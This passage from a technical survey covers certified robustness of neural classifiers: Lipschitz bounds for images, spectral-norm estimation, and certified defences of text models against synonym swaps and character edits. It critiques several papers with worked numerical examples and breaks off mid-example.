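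The extra computation may also improve the bound less than it seems to. For a three-layer MNIST network, Kuang and colleagues obtained a product bound of 26.8. A layer-by-layer semidefinite method called ECLipsE lowered it to 17.9 in nearly five minutes. Rescaling the hidden units to minimise the product took half a minute and gave 21.9, more than half of the improvement. Semidefinite bounds also ignore biases, which determine whether units are steep at the same inputs, so they have to allow for the worst case.

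### Bounds for one picture at a time

Hein and Andriushchenko argued early on that a certificate needs only the slopes near the picture, but their own calculation was practical for just one hidden layer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, found a simpler way that works at greater depth:

1. Use interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper limits through the network, to find the range of each hidden unit's input over the whole ball around the picture.
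2. Find the ReLU units whose upper limit is zero or less. They output zero for every picture in the ball, so delete their rows from the weight matrix before them and their columns from the one after.
3. Multiply the spectral norms of the smaller matrices.

Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the resulting bound is never looser than the global one. It tightens most when the deleted units lie along the direction the matrix stretches most. For instance, if a layer multiplies one input by 3 and another by 1, and the first unit is off throughout the ball, the layer's norm drops from 3 to 1.

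To delete more units, Huang and colleagues gave each ReLU a ceiling, learned in training, that makes its output constant for large inputs as well as negative ones. They also added a loss term that favours constant units. Together, these changes removed more than 45% of the rows and columns. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) works through the layers, narrowing the range of slopes each activation can have near the picture, and uses these ranges in a semidefinite bound.

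Local Lipschitz bounds are less convenient than global ones. Leino and colleagues point out that a global constant can be computed once, in advance, whereas a local one has to be recomputed for every new picture and takes memory for each picture in a batch. CLEVER, a faster method described in a review by Luo and colleagues, estimates the local constant by sampling gradients near the picture and extrapolating to the largest one. But the estimate may be too low, so it cannot be used to prove robustness.

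### Training for the bound

Much of the looseness in the product bound disappears when training penalises the bound itself. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has norm 2 and the product is 4. Replacing both matrices with the identity lowers the product to 1 without changing the function. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for any stack of linear layers that together compute the identity, the product is smallest exactly when every layer stretches all directions equally, and that it then equals the true constant.

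Real networks are nonlinear, but they usually have far more parameters than they need, so training has plenty of room to lower the bound without changing the function much. Leino and colleagues found far tighter bounds on their trained GloRo networks than on ordinary ones. Kuang and colleagues trained with only the product bound and a new activation that outputs the cosine and sine of each value. On MNIST, their networks reached a lower training loss than Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL networks at seven of ten Lipschitz limits. The practical difference was small, since every method's test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% at every limit.

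### The gap between L2 and L-infinity

Tightening the Lipschitz constant doesn't help if the certificate covers the wrong kind of perturbation. Most of the networks in earlier sections have L2 certificates, while most attacks on CIFAR-10 limit the largest change to any single value. An L2 radius of 36/255, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, allows a change of only 0.65/255 per value. Covering the usual limit of 8/255 per value would take an L2 radius of 1.74.

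Training for such a large radius is stricter than necessary. An L2 ball of radius 1.74 also contains the perturbation that turns one black pixel white, which has length √3, or about 1.73. The network would have to withstand this change even though an attacker limited to 8/255 per value could never make it.

The obvious alternative is to build the network for the L-infinity norm from the start, by keeping the absolute weights in every row of every matrix from adding up to more than one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved that this fails badly if the activation acts on each unit separately, as ReLU does. A simple task is enough to show it. Each of n inputs is 0 or 1, and the network has to tell the all-zero input from the n inputs that contain a single 1. The two classes are a distance of 1 apart in the L-infinity norm,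 so the best possible certified radius is 1/2. The score "largest input minus 1/2" achieves it. A standard network can't:

1. Start from the all-zero input and switch on input i. A unit in the first layer changes by at most the size of its weight for that input. Added up over all n choices of i, these changes come to at most 1.
2. The activation has slope at most one, so it cannot enlarge any of them.
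3. A unit in the next layer combines the earlier ones with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, so its own changes, again added up over all i, also come to at most 1. The same is true of every later layer and of the final score.
4. For at least one i, the score therefore changes by no more than 1/n. The all-zero input and this other input need scores on opposite sides of zero, so one of them has a certified radius of at most 1/(2n).

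With 3,072 inputs, that is about 0.04/255 instead of 127/255. Depth doesn't help, because the total never grows from one layer to the next.

The argument fails for activations that compare units with one another. MaxMin, for example, can find the largest of 3,072 numbers by comparing them in pairs over twelve rounds. L-infinity-distance networks, which the same research group introduced in 2021, build the comparison into every unit. Each unit has a list of weights w and computes

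output = largest of |xᵢ − wᵢ| over all i, plus b

If each input changes by at most ε, the output also changes by at most ε, whatever the weights are. The weights therefore don't need to be normalised or made orthogonal, and a single unit with all weights at zero and b = −1/2 solves the task above. Learning is harder, though, because only one input determines each unit's output for a given picture, so that picture updates only one weight per unit. To deal with this, training starts with a smoother norm and gradually moves towards L-infinity.

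### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Even the best certified networks misclassify more unaltered pictures than ordinary networks do. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether pictures of different classes are sometimes too similar for any classifier to be both accurate and robust, which would make this loss unavoidable. In CIFAR-10, the closest training pictures from different classes differ by about 0.21 in their most different value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A boundary halfway between them would leave room for changes of about 27/255 to every value, more than three times the usual limit.

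They also describe a classifier that uses this gap between classes. Its score for each class is the distance from the input to the nearest example of that class, and it predicts the class with the smallest distance. Each distance changes by at most as much as the input moves, so the classifier is smooth, and it is correct on every well-separated example and in a region around it. But computing the scores for a new picture requires knowing where all the examples of each class lie, including those nobody has collected. The result shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not how to learn it from 50,000 pictures.

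Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how large a network must be to fit its training data smoothly. For n training examples with d input values each and a network with p parameters, they prove that, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n · d / p)

The proof uses a counting argument. When the dimension d is high, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the space, so a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L has only about an e^(−nd/L²) chance of matching n partly random labels. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p substantially different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L².

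Fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters. A network with 25 million parameters, the size Prach and colleagues used to compare layers, would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 2.5, with images scaled so that a typical one has length one.

These figures are rough guides at best. The law assumes that the labels are partly random and that the network fits this randomness, but CIFAR-10's labels are mostly correct. It also assumes that the inputs spread out in all d dimensions. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so photographs vary mainly in far fewer directions, and this smaller effective dimension should replace d. If it were 100, for example, five million parameters would be enough.

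Prach and Lampert's networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones, so network size does not seem to be the main obstacle there. More training data recovers some of the lost accuracy, so at least part of the loss is avoidable.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounded ones

The certificate formula is proved for exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Tobler and colleagues (2025) wrote a certifier for GloRo networks and proved it correct in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. In the process, they found exploitable flaws in the original GloRo code. Brau and colleagues recount one demonstration in which the flawed code certified a model on 98.42% of the MNIST test set at an L2 radius of 1.58, but more images had adversarial examples within that radius than a valid certificate would allow. Leino and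 colleagues had reported 63% at that radius as the best result to date.

Brau and colleagues also criticise the common use of power iteration. This method estimates the spectral norm by measuring how much the matrix stretches one particular vector, so its estimates approach the norm from below. Dividing the margin by an estimate that is too low gives a radius that is too large.

Gram iteration, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues introduced in 2023, overestimates the largest singular value, whereas power iteration underestimates it. Each round replaces the matrix with its own transpose times itself, which squares every singular value. After k rounds, the method takes the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never below the largest singular value of the resulting matrix. It then takes the square root k more times to undo the squarings. The table compares Gram iteration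 and power iteration for a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, starting power iteration from an equal mix of the two singular directions.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.001 |

Errors compound across layers, so if one round of power iteration leaves a 4% error in each of ten layers, the certified radius would be overstated by almost half. Gram iteration needs more computation per round because it multiplies whole matrices, but stopping it early at worst makes the certificate smaller than necessary.

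Neither method removes rounding errors in the arithmetic. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about LipNeXt, which trains at reduced precision to save computation, so rounding errors at any step could invalidate its Lipschitz constant. One can guard against this by computing an upper bound on the constant from the trained weights at high precision, then dividing the margin by that bound instead of by the assumed constant of one.

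### Changes that no small ball contains

A certificate can be valid even when the prediction is wrong. To certify that a prediction is correct, a model would need access to the true label when it is used, and Brau and colleagues say no current approach comes close to this.

A small L2 ball also excludes many changes that wouldn't stop a person from recognising the object in a picture. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 1% of the full range is a perturbation of length 0.55, about four times the standard radius of 36/255. Adding a white sticker of 5 × 5 pixels to a black background is a perturbation of length 8.7. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half white, moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 values from one extreme to the other, a perturbation of length 9.8. Small rotations also produce large perturbations in pictures with sharp edges.

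In principle, the theory can handle such changes, since the certificate needs only a measure of distance and a bound on how fast the scores change with it. Brau and colleagues note that the derivation doesn't require the inputs to be images. For the shifted edge, one could measure distance in pixels of movement. Each pixel of movement changes the picture by an L2 distance of 9.8, so if intermediate positions blend the two shades, an L2 radius of 36/255 certifies a shift of 0.014 pixels. To certify a shift of a whole pixel, a network would have to be far less sensitive to movement than to other changes of the same L2 length, but an ordinary 1-Lipschitz constraint sets the same limit on sensitivity in every direction.

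## What is a small change to a text, and can word swaps be bounded?

For images, the L2 norm of the pixel changes is a workable distance because pixels can change by very small amounts that leave the picture looking the same. But the smallest edit to a text inserts, deletes or replaces a whole character, and changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "good" becomes "bad". Texts also vary in length, so one cannot simply subtract a text of nine words from a text of ten.

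### Embedding distance and edit distance

A text model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. GloVe, a widely used set of ready-made embeddings, gives each word a vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. The rest of the network computes with real numbers, as an image classifier does, so the same methods can bound its Lipschitz constant with respect to the embeddings. The difficulty is relating a distance between embeddings to a change in the text.

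One alternative is the Levenshtein distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements of characters that turn one text into another. It handles texts of different lengths but ignores meaning, so "good" is one edit from "food" and nine from "excellent". Embeddings capture more of the meaning, though not reliably. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that "good" and "bad" often appear in the same contexts, so they lie close together in an embedding like GloVe.

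The two distances differ most when a word is added or removed. If someone inserts one word at the start of a 100-word text, every later word shifts by one position, so a position-by-position comparison finds a different word almost everywhere. In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) report an average distance of 8.54 between two words in their 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings. If each position changes by that much, the insertion moves the text by an L2 distance of roughly 85.

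### How large a margin does one swap require?

Even without insertions, the distances are large. Suppose swapping one word moves its embedding by 5 units. A model that is 1-Lipschitz from embeddings to scores can certify its prediction against this swap only if the margin exceeds 5 · √2, or about 7.1. Ten such swaps move the text by 5 · √10, or about 15.8 units, and require a margin above about 22.4.

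Shrinking all the embeddings by a factor of ten doesn't help, because the largest possible margins shrink by the same factor. Suppose two texts from different classes are 12 units apart. Their certified radii can add up to at most 12, because otherwise some point between them would have to have two different predictions. If the radii are equal, each is at most 6 and each margin is at most 8.5, which is enough for the swap. After the shrinking, the swap moves the text by only 0.5 units and requires a margin of only 0.71. But the texts are now 1.2 units apart, so the largest equal radii are 0.6 and the largest equal margins are 0.85, and the swap takes up the same share of the radius as before.

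The scale of the embeddings is irrelevant because a certificate depends on how far harmless swaps move a text relative to its distance from texts of other classes. If replacing "good" with "bad" moves a review by 8 units, no 1-Lipschitz model can classify both versions correctly and certify both against swaps that move them by 5 units.

La Malfa and colleagues use the maximal safe radius, which is the distance from a text to the decision boundary when only chosen words may change. To remove the effect of the embedding's scale, they divide this radius by the embedding's diameter, the greatest distance that a word's vector can move. If the radius exceeds the diameter, no replacement for those words, even a nonsensical one, can change the prediction.

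The exact radius is NP-hard to compute, so the paper computes lower and upper bounds on it. The lower bound comes from enclosing each activation function between two straight lines and propagating the resulting bounds through the network. The upper bound comes from searching for real words that change the prediction. In one example, replacing "art" with "graffiti" in "this is art paying homage to art" changed the prediction from positive to negative.

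On single sentences from film reviews, the average lower bound for one-word swaps was 27.8% of the diameter with five-dimensional embeddings trained together with the classifier. It fell to 2.3% with 25 dimensions and 0.2% with 100. With small embeddings trained this way, some longer film reviews had lower bounds above the diameter, so they were provably safe against any one-word swap. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that longer texts are more robust because the decision depends on many words.

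However, the lower and upper bounds were far apart. With 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings, the lower bound averaged 0.7% of the diameter on the short texts, while the distance to the nearest successful replacement averaged 65% (counting the full diameter when the search found nothing). Loose estimates probably explain part of the gap. The gap also exists because almost every point in the ball around a word corresponds to no word, so an attacker who has to write actual words cannot reach it.

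### Interval bounds over synonyms

Most defences replace the ball with a list of allowed swaps. A common rule lets the attacker replace each word with any of its eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5. Distance is measured between GloVe vectors after counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. The attacker may swap every word at once. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, estimate that this allows an average of 6¹⁰⁸ (about 10⁸⁴) versions of a film review, too many to test.

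In 2019, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used interval bound propagation to cover all versions in one calculation. Take the word "good" with two allowed replacements and, for simplicity, two-dimensional embeddings:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| great | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| fine | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Suppose a hidden unit subtracts the second number from the first and applies a ReLU. The score is the unit's output minus 0.3, and a positive score means a positive review.

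1. Find the range of each number over the three words. The first lies between 0.6 and 1.4, the second between 0.2 and 0.8.
2. Compute the range of the subtraction. Its lowest value is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and its highest is 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2.
3. Apply the ReLU to both limits, which gives 0 and 1.2.
4. Subtract 0.3. The score lies between −0.3 and 0.9.

The lower limit is negative, so there is no certificate, even though the scores for the actual words are all positive (0.3, 0.3 and 0.1). This happens because step 1 allows the pair (0.6, 0.8), which combines the first number of "fine" with the second number of "great" and does not correspond to any word.

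A Lipschitz bound does slightly worse here. "Great" is 0.57 units from "good", and the subtraction has a Lipschitz constant of √2, so its result can move by up to 0.8 from its original value of 0.6. That gives a range of −0.2 to 1.4 before the ReLU.

Training can reduce the looseness by including the worst loss within the intervals, so that the network learns weights that keep them narrow. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) tested Jia and colleagues' method on a convolutional network. The method certified 79.7% of IMDB film reviews, which are labelled positive or negative, but only 14.0% of texts in an Amazon dataset.

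The intervals widen from layer to layer, so this approach suits shallow networks. Yang and colleagues left it out of their tests on BERT, a large pre-trained language model, because existing interval methods could not verify it tightly. Interval training also lowers accuracy on unaltered texts. In their IMDB tests, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.7% for a convolutional network and from 89.1% to 77.6% for an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads word by word and carries a memory.

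### Training on the convex hull

The smallest convex region containing a set of synonyms is their convex hull, which consists of every weighted average of their vectors. In the example above, the hull is a thin triangle with the three words at its corners. The subtraction reaches its largest and smallest values at corners, so its range over the hull is exactly 0.4 to 0.6.

Dong and colleagues use the hull for adversarial training. The attack moves each word to a point

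v = w₁ · v(good) + w₂ · v(great) + w₃ · v(fine)

where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. A softmax produces the weights from unconstrained numbers, so gradient steps can adjust those numbers freely without leaving the hull. Training runs ten such steps per batch to find a harmful mixture, then teaches the network to give nearly the same prediction for it as for the original text.

A mixture of half "great" and half "fine" is not a word, so the attack includes a penalty on the entropy of its weights, which measures how spread out they are. The penalty pushes the attack towards a single synonym. With a convolutional network on IMDB, it raised accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS, an attack that greedily replaces the most influential words with synonyms.

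The shape of the region made a large difference. An LSTM trained on the hull kept 77.1% accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack, against 59.6% with interval training and 11.7% with adversarial training in an L2 ball. Unlike interval training, the hull method provides no certified guarantee, because gradient steps may miss the worst mixture. It does work with larger models, and raised BERT's accuracy under a genetic search attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but it lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%.

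Much of the benefit seems to come from the word vectors. Dong and colleagues froze the vectors from hull training and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. The new LSTM had 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with ordinary GloVe vectors.

### Moving the synonyms together

Yang and colleagues change the embedding distances directly. For each word in a training text, they add a triplet loss:

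loss = average distance to synonyms − average of min(distance, α) over random words + α

Suppose α is 6, two synonyms are 1 and 2 units away, and two random words are 4 and 9 units away. The loss is 1.5 − (4 + 6)/2 + 6 = 2.5. Lowering it pulls the synonyms closer and pushes the word at distance 4 away. The word at distance 9 is already further away than α, so it counts as 6 and is not pushed. For GloVe, Yang and colleagues set α to 70% of the average word distance, which is about 6.

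This makes harmless swaps shorter relative to other changes, which is the ratio that matters for a Lipschitz certificate. If synonyms were 0.5 units apart, a 1-Lipschitz model would need a margin of only 0.71 for one swap. But Yang and colleagues don't limit the Lipschitz constant of the later layers, so their method gives no certificate. In their tests, a convolutional network kept 81.1% accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack and lost less than two points on unaltered reviews.

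The extreme version of this idea gives all synonyms the same vector, so swapping one for another cannot change the prediction. But synonyms form chains, and merging a whole chain also merges the words at its opposite ends, which do not mean the same thing. Dong and colleagues tried this on IMDB and got 71.3% accuracy both with and without an attack, about eleven points below their own method's accuracy on unaltered reviews.

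### The growth bound matrix

The closest relative of Lipschitz regularisation in this literature penalises a table of slopes. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix M for a function F. Each entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how steeply output i can change with input number j, anywhere in the input space. If the inputs change by δ, then

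change in output i ≤ Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + …

The growth bound can be much tighter than a bound from a single Lipschitz constant. Suppose an output changes by at most 3 per unit of the first input and 0.1 per unit of the second. If the first input moves by 0.1 and the second by 1, the growth bound is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The L2 Lipschitz bound is about 3.0, because it must also hold when the whole change points in the steepest direction.

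Bouri and Saoud also state that the largest entry of M is a Lipschitz constant of the function. This is true only if the input change is measured as the sum of absolute changes. For the function x₁ + x₂, both entries of M are 1, but increasing both inputs by 1 changes the output by 2, which is more than the L2 length of the input change, about 1.41.

The training loss is a weighted average of the usual cross-entropy and the sum of all entries of M. Computing the entries depends on the architecture:

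- A text convolutional network slides filters over a few words at a time and keeps each filter's strongest response. Each entry of M is the largest absolute weight that the filter can apply to that input number at any position.
- S4, a state space model, updates a memory with fixed linear maps. Its slopes are constant, so the entries are absolute values of products of the weight matrices.
- In an LSTM, the slopes depend on gates that open and close with the input. The method uses interval arithmetic to find the steepest possible slope for each entry.

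The penalty needs little computation. With it, an epoch on IMDB took 25 seconds for an LSTM that reads in both directions (a BiLSTM), compared with almost five minutes for interval training. The penalty also reduced the sum of entries it targets, from 96.5 to 45.3 for the BiLSTM and from about 10,500 to 4,000 for the convolutional network.

Bouri and Saoud describe the result as certified robustness and cite 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB. In their results table, however, 84.3% is the accuracy under one attack, PSO, which searches for replacements with a swarm of candidate texts. The same convolutional network reached 76.3% under another attack, PWWS. Both figures are empirical, and Bouri and Saoud do not count how many texts their bound proves safe.

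Like Parseval training, the method is a penalty and gives no guarantee. Turning M into a certificate would take further steps. For the convolutional network, M covers the computation only up to the filters' strongest responses, so it would have to be extended through the layer that computes the class scores. For the LSTM and S4, M describes one reading step, so the effect of an early word would have to be followed through every later step. One could compare the possible change with the margin only after these steps.

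Accuracy under attack varies widely between architectures. S4 with the penalty kept only 49.4% accuracy under PWWS and 42.6% under PSO. With BERT, accuracy was 90.6% under TextFooler, another synonym attack, compared with 10.3% for BERT without a defence. But none of the three formulas covers BERT's attention layers. Bouri and Saoud fed BERT embeddings into a BiLSTM or convolutional network, and a matrix for those later layers does not limit how far a word swap moves BERT's own output.

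### Adding curvature

A follow-up, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, adds a limit on curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes themselves change. The smooth growth bound tensor T has one entry for each output i and each pair of inputs j and k, which bounds the corresponding second derivative. The paper's guarantee is

change in output i ≤ sum of Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ · sum of Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

For a convolutional network with the smooth activation tanh, each entry of T is the product of two filter weights and the largest curvature of tanh, about 0.77. If the largest weights on two inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, the entry is about 0.077. For an LSTM, the calculation again uses interval arithmetic. The training loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy, the growth bound penalty and the sum of all entries of T.

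This formula gives a looser bound than the earlier one, although the paper presents it as a tighter certificate. M limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum bounds the whole change by itself, and the second sum can only increase the bound. Curvature would help if the first term used the actual slope at the given text. Suppose the slope there is 0.5, the steepest slope anywhere is 3, the curvature is at most 2 and the input moves by 0.1. The first-order bound is 0.30 and the S-GBT bound is 0.31, but a bound using the actual slope would be 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. That version would also require average pooling, because keeping only the strongest response makes the slope change abruptly.

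Penalising curvature could still be useful in training. On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics, the reported accuracy of a convolutional network under the PSO attack was 90.7% with S-GBT, against 67.3% with the growth bound matrix. These scores aren't directly comparable, because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the model already classified correctly, while the earlier paper attacked randomly chosen ones. The S-GBT network classified 63.3% of unaltered questions correctly, so its accuracy under attack over all questions is about 0.633 · 0.907, or 57%.

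The table shows accuracy on IMDB. Yang et al. report the same figures as Bouri and Saoud for the first three rows, which suggests the results are roughly comparable. The S-GBT figures under attack include the same correction.

| Defence | Convolutional, unaltered | Convolutional, PWWS | BiLSTM, unaltered | BiLSTM, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 0.6% | 89.1% | 0.2% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 67.5% |
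| Convex hull | 84.8% | 74.0% | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| Metric learning | 88.1% | 81.1% | 87.2% | 79.0% |
| Growth bound matrix | 90.2% | 76.3% | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| S-GBT, corrected | 79.4% | 63.8% | 88.4% | 76.1% |

With the correction, S-GBT falls below the growth bound matrix in all twelve comparisons (two datasets, two architectures and three attacks). The correction assumes that accuracy on the full test set also holds for the texts the attacks drew from. That assumption would have to be badly wrong to reverse the larger differences.

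Metric learning beats the growth bound matrix under PWWS on IMDB, but Bouri and Saoud did not include metric learning in their comparison. Under PSO, the growth bound matrix does better, scoring 84.3% against about 81% or less for metric learning. Interval training is the only method in the table with a procedure for proving that individual predictions are safe.

### Voting over swapped words

SAFER adapts randomized smoothing to text. It swaps each word at random for one from a fixed set of similar words, instead of adding Gaussian noise. It needs only the classifier's predicted labels on many randomly altered copies of the text, so it works even with BERT.

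The certificate comes from the overlap between the random sets. Suppose the attacker replaces "good" with "great". If the two words have equally large sets and share 95% of their members, the random copies are 95% the same as before, and no class can gain or lose more than 5% of the vote. For several swaps, the overlaps multiply. Overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90 give 0.855, so each class's share of the vote can shift by at most 0.145. The prediction is safe if the winning class leads by more than twice that, or 29 percentage points.

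With many swaps the product soon becomes small. Twenty words with an overlap of 0.95 each give a product of 0.36, and then no lead is large enough for a certificate. SAFER still certifies most IMDB reviews when the attacker may swap every word, because of how it builds the random sets. Each set contains all the words connected to the original by a chain of synonyms, or only the 100 most similar if there are more than 100. Two synonyms in a group of fewer than 100 connected words therefore have identical sets, so swapping one for the other doesn't affect the vote.

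The limit of 100 is a compromise, as Ye and colleagues found with a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Largest set size | Unaltered | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Small sets of replacement words overlap too little for a certificate, while large ones include words that no longer fit. SAFER certified 87.4% of IMDB reviews with BERT, compared with 79.7% for interval training with a convolutional network. On the Amazon texts, SAFER certified 24.9% with a convolutional network, compared with 14.0% for interval training.

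Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply smoothing to large language models and certify a number of changed words. Their method hides a random selection of words in each copy, fills the gaps with synonyms, discards copies whose meaning seems to have drifted, and takes a vote among the rest. If n is the number of words, s the number kept and d the number the attacker changed, the chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

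Δ = 1 − (ways to choose s of n − d words) / (ways to choose s of n words)

If two of ten words stay visible, Δ is 0.2 for one changed word and 0.38 for two. The winner's lead must exceed 2γΔ, where γ is the largest probability that keeping a changed word alters the answer. In the worst case γ is 1, so the lead must exceed 0.40 for one changed word and 0.76 for two. A vote of 85% to 15%, a lead of 0.70, is therefore enough for one but not for two. Wang and colleagues instead set γ roughly equal to the winner's share of the vote, here 0.85. This lowers the requirement for two words to 0.64, so the certified radius doubles from one word to two.

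This approximation assumes that the model's answer does not depend on whether a copy keeps a changed word. A model that relies on a few decisive words would violate this assumption. Another problem with the proof is that it treats two copies as identical whenever all the changed words are hidden, which is true if the visible words alone determine how the hidden words are replaced. But finding a synonym for a hidden word requires knowing that word, and the attacker may have changed it.

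With ChatGPT-3.5 and 1,000 copies per text, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for short film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. An older method that leaves the gaps empty averaged 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. These radii apply to a shortened text, because a language model first removes the words it classifies as unimportant. Wang and colleagues do not certify this step, so an attacker who changes the full text could also affect which words remain.

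### Who writes the word list?

Interval bounds, hull training, metric learning and SAFER assume the defender knows which replacements the attacker may use. SAFER also assumes replacements are symmetric, so if "great" can replace "good", "good" can replace "great". A certificate does not cover words missing from the replacement list, even obvious synonyms, and a poor synonym on the list forces the model to ignore a real difference in meaning.

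Attacks draw their word swaps from different lists. PWWS takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, the genetic attack and TextFooler use neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, and PSO uses a database that breaks words down into units of meaning. The choice of list can matter a great deal. SAFER certified 87.4% of IMDB reviews with BERT under its own list, but Bouri and Saoud report 9.5% accuracy for it under TextFooler. Both figures can be correct if TextFooler used words outside SAFER's list, although Bouri and Saoud may also have tested the defence in a different form.

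Bouri and Saoud criticise certified defences for relying on the attacker's list of replacements. Their own penalty doesn't use one because the growth bound matrix covers every possible change δ to the embeddings. But a certificate based on that matrix would have to limit the size of δ, which again means deciding which replacements are allowed. CluCERT makes the weakest assumption of these methods because its radius counts changed words regardless of what replaces them, but that radius covers only a few words per text.

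All of these methods also assume that the attacker replaces words one for one, so their guarantees don't cover inserting a harmless word such as "very".

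## Can a text classifier be certified against character edits?

A certificate against added or removed characters needs a distance between texts of different lengths, such as the Levenshtein distance. By that measure, "a dull film" and "a full films" are two edits apart, one replacement and one insertion.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduced LipsLev, which bounds how much each edit can change the margin of a convolutional text classifier. A single forward pass gives a certified radius as a whole number of edits. Brau and colleagues call it a first step in bringing Lipschitz certificates to language. However, the published bound fails for some insertions and deletions, as a counterexample below shows, so a valid certificate needs a larger constant.

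Even a perfect classifier could not have a certificate for every text, because a single replacement turns "now worth seeing" into "not worth seeing".

### A distance for sequences of vectors

The Levenshtein distance compares strings of characters, but the layers inside a network pass on sequences of vectors. To multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants together, LipsLev also needs a distance between these sequences. It uses the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty), which Chen and Ng published in 2004. Inserting or deleting a vector adds that vector's norm to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the norm of their difference. The ERP distance is the smallest total among all the ways to turn one sequence into the other.

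In the sequences (2, 5, 4) and (5, 4), each vector is a single number. Deleting the 2 adds 2 to the distance and leaves two identical sequences, so the ERP distance is 2. Comparing the original sequences position by position, with a zero added at the end of the shorter one, would give 3 + 1 + 4 = 8.

The Levenshtein distance is the special case in which each character is represented by a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that character's position and zeros elsewhere, and the vectors are measured in the L-infinity norm. Every insertion, deletion or replacement then counts as exactly 1.

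### From edits to a margin

The classifier looks up an embedding for each character and applies one or more convolutions, each followed by a ReLU. It adds up the resulting vectors over all positions and computes the class scores from the total. For any two classes, the theorem in the paper is

change in margin ≤ W · K₁ · … · K_l · E · number of edits

Each factor belongs to one part of the network:

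- E is the most that one edit can move the sequence of embeddings. An insertion or deletion costs at most the norm of the largest embedding, and a replacement at most the largest distance between two embeddings. E is the larger of these two numbers.
- K is the constant of a convolution. A convolution with a window of q positions has one weight matrix for each position, and K is the sum of the q matrix norms.
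- W is the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the final layer.

The ReLU and the sum over positions both have Lipschitz constant 1, so they don't change the product of the constants. The certified radius is the margin divided by that product, rounded down. There is no factor of √2 because the bound applies directly to the margin.

Suppose E is 2, the matrix norms for a window of three positions are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and W is 0.5. The norms sum to 2, so the product is 2 · 2 · 0.5 = 2, and a margin of 4.6 would certify two edits.

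LipsLev fixes the product at one during training by dividing each layer's output by that layer's constant. In the example, this lowers the margin from 4.6 to 2.3, which again certifies two edits. After training, one can divide the weights by the constants, so the finished classifier needs no extra computation. The certificate can also use a slightly smaller constant for each text, because only characters in the text can be replaced.

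### Why insertions break the bound

The proof for the convolution treats the q positions in the window separately and uses the alignment of the two sequences that gives the smallest distance for each. But all q positions have to share one alignment, which can give a larger total distance. The sequences (1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) have an ERP distance of zero, because inserting a zero adds nothing to the distance. A convolution that adds neighbouring numbers, with zeros beyond the ends, turns them into (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), which are 2 apart. Because the distance grows from zero to 2, this convolution has no finite Lipschitz constant under ERP distance.

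The whole classifier can violate the theorem as well. Let the letter "a" have the embedding 1 and "b" the embedding 0, so that E is 1. Use one filter of width ten with weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, which gives K = 10, and let W be 1. The theorem then limits the effect of one edit to 10. Now take a long text "abababab…" and delete an "a" from the middle:

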